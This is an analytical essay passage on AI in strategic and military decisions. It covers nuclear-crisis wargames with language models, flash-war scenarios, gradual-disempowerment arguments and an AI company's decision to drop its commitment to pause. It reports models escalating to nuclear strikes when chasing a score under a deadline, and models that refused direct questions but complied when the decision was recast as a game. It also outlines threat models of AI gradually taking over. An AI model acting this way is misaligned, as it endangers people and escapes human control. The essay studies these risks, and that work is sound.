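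In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) varied the objectives of AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. The players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, but used nuclear weapons when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that escalation depends heavily on a model's objective, although League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't rule out other explanations.

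Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation more to the models' training. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and relatively little of it covers how to end a crisis. Both explanations could be partly right, since an instruction to win may lead a model to draw on that writing. Panda and Reddie also point out that these simulations provide data about language models, not about how human leaders would behave.

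The models may also treat a simulated crisis as just a game. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 justified its tactical strikes on turn 19 partly by noting that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)". A player would describe a game that way, and a model advising a real government might answer differently or refuse.

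The results are still relevant to real use, because military planners also give software objectives, measures of success and lists of options. A model that focuses too narrowly on a score in a simulation could do the same with a badly chosen measure in a planning tool.

### Small samples and newer models

With so few games, chance could explain some of the results. If the type of game had no effect on GPT-5.2's chances of winning, a difference at least as large as the one between its 0–4 and 6–2 records would still occur about 6% of the time. The same is true of Claude's record. GPT-5.2 also went from reaching the nuclear-strike level in one game out of six to reaching it in all eight, a change that would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain this change, but the calculation can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

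Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested. Payne wrote in February that work tracking behaviour across model generations was planned or under way, but no rerun of the tournament with late-2026 models appears to be public.

The closest test of newer models is informal. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy an enemy missile battery, killing 1,000 enemy civilians to save 1,000 of their own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 21 of 32 trials against a fictional country, 27 of 32 against China and none of 32 against the United States. The pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5, two other models from the same company. Fitoussi did not compare crises with and without deadlines. But if models from one company and generation differ this much, Payne's results can't predict how a newer model would behave. Results from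 simulations with imaginary countries may not apply to real ones either.

The tournament's most useful result is that GPT-5.2 looked restrained in open-ended games but was far more aggressive in games with deadlines. A model's behaviour without a deadline may therefore not predict its behaviour under one, so anyone who wants to rely on a newer model's restraint needs to test it in both conditions. This result does not depend on the models being current or the percentages being precise.

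### A deadline in a story

In Payne's tournament, a model went through the same stages of assessment, prediction and decision on every turn, whether it had one turn left or 20, so a closer deadline did not give it less time to think. People in the aircraft experiments, by contrast, had only seven or ten seconds to judge what they saw. The tournament therefore doesn't show how a model decides with less computation. Testing that would require running the same crisis several times with different limits on how much the model could reason before answering.

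The deadline made waiting riskier, because a side that is losing on turn 5 can hope to recover later but one losing on the last turn can't. This resembles Schelling's concern about situations that reward haste, though here the pressure to act quickly comes from a fixed end date rather than the advantage of striking first.

The end of the game also removed the main reason for restraint, because the rival could not retaliate after a nuclear strike on the last turn. A real government would still face retaliation after a deadline passed, so a better simulation would continue for several turns after the deadline and score those turns too.

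*MemeEconomy* (2026) studied AI agents that had to earn points called karma in a simulated economy. Raising the target increased the study's measure of harmful behaviour by an average of about nine percentage points. Telling the agents that the simulation would remove them if they missed the target had a much larger effect. Adding a history of losses and blaming language had no further effect. If the same is true in a crisis, the prospect of final defeat may matter more than the deadline. Payne's design can't separate the two, because the deadline was also the moment when defeat became final.

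According to Common Dreams, Tong Zhao, a nuclear-policy researcher at Princeton, told New Scientist that military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when they have very little time to decide. A government in that position might be running out of time, facing defeat, or both, and testing a model only in open-ended crises would not show how it behaves under those conditions.

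## How far the evidence applies to strategic choices

The crisis simulations involved strategic choices, but only in a game. Most of the real-world evidence concerns smaller decisions, such as whether to fire one interceptor or block one order. The table compares four kinds of decision from the earlier evidence with a fifth, the direction of an AI company, which includes what it builds, how fast it releases new models and when it stops.

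| | Trading | Missile defence | Target approval | Nuclear launch | Direction of an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time budget | Microseconds | Seconds to about a minute | Minutes for a moving target, often days for a fixed one | About ten minutes under launch on warning, otherwise longer | Weeks to years |
| Clarity of the goal | High | High, once the crew knows what is approaching | Mixed, because military gain and civilian harm conflict | Low | Low, because profit, safety and public benefit can conflict |
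| Speed of feedback | Under a second | Seconds | Hours to months | Too slow to help | Months to years |
| Reversibility | Partial, at a cost | None after a hit | None after a strike | None | Partial |
| Preset limits | Easy to state and enforce | Workable, but friendly aircraft can fall within them | Workable for areas and target types, weak against bad data | Hard to write for an unforeseen crisis | Possible, but hard to measure |
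| Outside body able to halt everything | An exchange or regulator | None | None | None | A government within its own borders, none worldwide |
| Does a rival set the pace? | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | Partly |

Trading has the best data but is the least typical case. Only trading combines a clear goal and fast feedback with an outside body that can stop everyone, so remedies such as batch auctions are hard to copy elsewhere. Nuclear launch and missile defence have similar time limits, but a ship's crew knows it wants to destroy the missile, while a president has to weigh deterrence, retaliation and the survival of the country, and can't learn from a mistake.

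The reasoning about incentives applies most widely, because a prisoner's dilemma works the same way whether a round lasts a microsecond or a year. The measurements are the hardest to extend to strategic choices. The rate at which pathologists followed wrong advice, for example, is almost no help in estimating how often a cabinet would.

### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has argued that automated forces could escalate a conflict much as trading programs crashed a market in 2010. He called this a "flash war" in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018).

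Suppose two hostile countries keep drones, ships and missile batteries near each other, and both have authorised these systems to return fire. A faulty sensor causes one system to fire. The other side's systems fire back, the first side's systems treat this as an attack, and the fighting spreads before either government knows it has begun. Armies have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to halt trading. Scharre told 80,000 Hours in an interview that there was no good way to call a timeout in a war.

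Whether the fighting dies out depends on how many further shots each shot provokes. If the average is a half, one accidental shot leads to a total of two, counting the first. If it is nine tenths, the total is ten. If it is 1.5, the fighting grows until the weapons run out or someone intervenes. In that last case, with ten seconds between a shot and the reply, there would be about 32 shots in the first minute. If people took ten minutes to approve each round of replies, it would take an hour to reach that number. Approval wouldn't reduce the average if everyone followed the same rules, but governments would have an hour to change them.

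Competition could push governments to hand decisions to faster automated systems. Scharre quoted Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster.

A flash war would be worse than a market crash because nobody can cancel a missile strike the way exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of 2010. It might also be easier to contain, because a battery can fire each missile only once. Trading programs can pass the same contract back and forth thousands of times, and cyberattacks have no such limit either.

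In *Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a circuit breaker for war. It would measure escalation by such things as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too quickly, a treaty would require every side's AI systems to pause or reduce their attacks, while surveillance continued. *Preventing a flash war* acknowledges that war has no central authority like a stock exchange, and that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the pause. An army that expects a pause may hurry to seize ground before it starts, much as Chinese investors seem to have hurried to sell before trading halted in 2016. Each side would also have to trust that the enemy's systems would comply.

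### Why a flash war may be unlikely

Many parts of a war are slow even when computers make the decisions. If an army needs one hour to decide on an attack and nine to move its troops and supplies, an instant decision cuts the total time by only 10%. Scharre agrees that machine control is narrow today, noting that navies have seldom used the automatic modes of their ship defences in combat. He thought a much wider shift might take several decades. AI has advanced quickly enough to make that forecast doubtful, although trucks and ships have not improved as quickly. The slow parts of war offer little protection against cyberattacks or missiles already within range of their targets.

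According to Scharre, senior American officers also want humans to stay in charge because they know machines make mistakes. An officer whose weapons might start a war has good reason to restrain them. But Scharre expects armies to adopt whatever works in battle, and political leaders can overrule cautious officers. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth wrote that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of imperfect alignment.

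Leaders also have days to make most strategic choices. In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers debated for six days before he announced a naval blockade of Cuba. Later in the crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and Kennedy decided not to retaliate. He could make that choice only because no automated American system had already fired back. Leaders who automate smaller military responses may therefore lose the time they would otherwise have for strategic choices.

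Scharre worries about such responses because, although people can follow a vague order like "defend yourself, but don't start a war", he doubts that AI would understand the consequences in the same way. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that developers could train language models to be cautious and consider the stakes. Current models can probably explain Scharre's order well, but it is less clear that they would follow it under pressure, since GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when Payne's games had deadlines.

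None of the military accidents examined earlier was a flash war. No automated system fired back in the cases of the Tornado, the airliner over the Strait of Hormuz or the American jets. Investigators have documented programs triggering one another in markets, but it is still an inference that weapons would do the same.

### Bounded tasks and judgement

The case for keeping people in charge of strategy doesn't depend only on speed. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that automation suits well-bounded tasks, which are rare in war. The article uses eight conditions that Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, drew up for machine learning. A task is a good candidate if:

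- it turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs
- there are many past examples to learn from
- the goal and the feedback are clear
- it needs no long reasoning from wide background knowledge
- nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision
- some errors are tolerable
- the situation does not change quickly
- it needs no special physical skill.

Tracking an incoming missile meets most of these conditions, but deciding whether to widen a war meets hardly any. If AI sped up war, the condition about change would be harder to meet, because a system's training would go out of date sooner. Enemies would also try to corrupt the system's data or fight in ways its training didn't cover.

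One of the article's examples is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on its software in the 1980s. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. Programmers often repaired military software in the field, but they would have no chance in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

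The article also argues that human judgement becomes more valuable as prediction gets easier. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet. Suppose an AI estimates a 70% chance that a neighbour is about to attack. Striking first then makes sense only if starting a needless war would be less than about 2.3 times as bad as being attacked first (0.7 divided by 0.3). Better software can improve the 70% estimate, but a government has to decide how bad each outcome would be.

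Some of this is out of date. The article treats AI as a tool for prediction, but AI agents now carry out long research projects that need extended reasoning and wide background knowledge, so the condition about reasoning rules out far less than it did in 2023. Parnas's objection has held up better, because even a very capable system can't practise on a war that has not happened. A government also still has to agree on its aims before it can give them to a machine.

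Even if judgement becomes more valuable, organisations may not pay for it. Before the Iran war, faster targeting made careful review more useful, but the Pentagon cut the staff who might have done it.

### Four ways strategy can pass to machines unnoticed

A government can lose control of a strategic choice without deciding to delegate it, if it writes rules long before a crisis and they no longer fit when the crisis comes. This has happened in single engagements, as with the Patriot launcher left in automatic mode in 2003. The best evidence for strategic choices predates computers. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the German army east against Russia instead of west. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, answered that nobody could improvise a deployment that had taken a year to plan. Historians disagree about how much such plans contributed to the war, but the episode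 shows that a plan can limit a ruler's choices even when no automated system is involved.

Recommendations can also narrow a leader's options. The officers Abraham interviewed gave evidence of this for individual targets in Gaza, but for strategy it is a reasonable conjecture. None of the models in Payne's games ever chose a concession. If a similar model drafted the options for a real president, it might leave out concessions, and the president might not notice. Nobody has shown that this has happened in a government.

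A third possibility is that a rival's automation creates the deadline. There is excellent evidence of this in trading. For war, Brown, Gould and Hamilton describe a scenario in which an AI system warns that Russian tanks are crossing into NATO territory and proposes several responses, and commanders with only minutes to decide accept its judgement. But there is no documented case of a government losing time for a strategic decision because a rival automated its decisions. The short deadlines for nuclear launch come from the speed of missiles and the choice to launch on warning. Automation could even lengthen them. Scharre noted that faster and more reliable detection might give a president more time.

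Finally, staff may lose the ability to decide without help. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators, and Hawley blamed poor training for the Patriot crews' reliance on their system. None of the experiments lasted long enough to measure such a loss. Organisations might also stop training people before the machines are ready, because expertise takes years to build and they expect to need less of it. A ministry that hired no new analysts for ten years could have nobody able to challenge its software. This is plausible but still a conjecture for strategic decisions.

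### Losing control through competition

Some AI researchers think competition could eventually transfer much of the economy and politics to AI in this gradual way. The 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, by Paul Christiano, argued that AI would make people much better at achieving whatever they could measure. Reducing reported crime, for example, is easier than preventing crime. If companies and governments competed on such measures, the results could look good for years while society moved away from what people wanted. Eventually, people might no longer understand the system well enough to correct it. Wiener had a similar fear, that a machine would win on points while the nation was destroyed.

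Andrew Critch put more weight on competition. In the 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, he imagined companies that automate their management and trade mainly with one another. The companies become so fast and complex that their boards can't tell what they are doing, and they gradually use up resources that people need to live. A cautious director can't stop this, because a less cautious company would take the business. Critch therefore thought making each AI system obey its owner might not be enough.

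*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument to the economy, culture and the state. It argues that these systems serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments have a reason to listen to citizens because they need their taxes and labour.

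If AI does the work, institutions depend less on people. Firms that keep close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and firms stop investing in human skills once they expect to automate them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens. The companies can also use their wealth to influence the laws and culture that might otherwise have restrained them.

People could grow richer even as their share of spending fell. If they did all the spending at first, and their total income then doubled while the economy became 20 times as large, they would do only a tenth of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and they fear it could go further, until AI systems outbid people for land and energy.

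Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. Workers, voters and governments usually resist changes that harm them, and an alarming forecast can itself provoke resistance. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but not to expect a safe outcome. Jedlička expects that resistance could bring serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and replied that the same companies and governments would be shaping public opinion at the time.

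Another objection is that AI systems that served their owners would warn them about such dangers. Owners could then press for regulation that also bound their competitors, so no company would lose by complying. Critch's story therefore holds only if the AI systems don't serve their owners or the owners can't agree among themselves. It is quite realistic that owners would fail to agree, as the prisoner's dilemma shows.

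The trading race offers some evidence for both sides. Programs took over individual trades, but people still owned the firms and regulators could still have slowed the race. People can therefore keep formal control for many years without using it to end a race that costs investors money, though they might be less passive if the race threatened their livelihoods.

### AI companies and the research they delegate

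AI companies are a useful test of these arguments because they face strong rivals and now use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic notes that this overstates the productivity gain.

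Claude also does research. In one project, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and how to score it, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

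Claude's judgement about what to try next is also improving. Anthropic had its models suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a poor path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. People at Anthropic therefore still had an advantage in judgement that spring, and they continued to set the company's direction.

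The pressure to delegate that judgement will probably grow as the rest of the work gets faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, ten of them for human direction and review. Removing the human part would save 10% of the time. If AI makes the other 90 days of work 50 times as fast, that work will take 1.8 days and the whole project will take 11.8. Removing the human part would then save 85% of the time. A company that once had plenty of time for careful review may come to see it as the main source of delay.

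Anthropic has reported that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads each proposed change, and in a retrospective test it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, which makes it useful but not sufficient on its own. One employee wrote that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one anecdote, but it describes the loss of understanding that Bainbridge warned about.

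### Anthropic's decision on pausing

Anthropic also cited competition as a reason for a strategic choice it made in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from its models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor didn't have equivalent ones. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause but kept the safeguards already in use.

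Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective-action problem as the main reason against pausing alone. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

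Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. The American government had also put competitiveness ahead of safety regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest level of security against theft by governments was "currently not possible".

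Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead in developing a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. The other is when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a leader will cut precautions in such a race, which is also where a promise to delay would matter most.

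Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has changed its default. It used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. In a repeated game, two players who start safe and then copy each other will stay safe, but if each waits for evidence that the other is safe, neither may ever become safe. Anthropic's new policy is less passive than waiting, because the company keeps its present safeguards whatever others do and promises to try to match any better measure a competitor adopts at similar cost.

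Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a pause could have been a convincing warning to governments. They worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitment without the new reporting that came with it. They were also concerned that some people had lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the old promise was firmer than it was. They added that if regulation is the only solution to a collective-action problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it.

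They nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to maintain a commitment it would break. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a model dangerous, since doing so could have forced it to stop. Under the new policy, it must publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally.

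Anthropic still writes those reports itself, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, nevertheless reviewed the part of the February report about automated research and expected the company to revise the public version.

Anthropic is right that one company's pause would not stop its competitors. But it also had a commercial interest in continuing, and nobody can observe what a pause would have led governments or rivals to do. The decision to continue is good evidence that competition can weaken a limit a company set for itself years earlier. It doesn't show a machine taking over strategy, because people made the choice openly and had plenty of time.

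It also shows that an AI company can rewrite its own preset limits whenever its board agrees, unlike a trader, who can't change a broker's order limit in the middle of a trade. Anthropic had issued three more versions of its policy by 26 May 2026.

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification would be difficult, because a company can hide a model's training much more easily than a country can hide a missile silo. Slow detection made restraint harder to sustain in the repeated game between two rivals, and detecting hidden training could take months. Verification alone wouldn't be enough if one company preferred racing to pausing together. A company slightly behind the leaders might see their pause as its best chance to overtake them.
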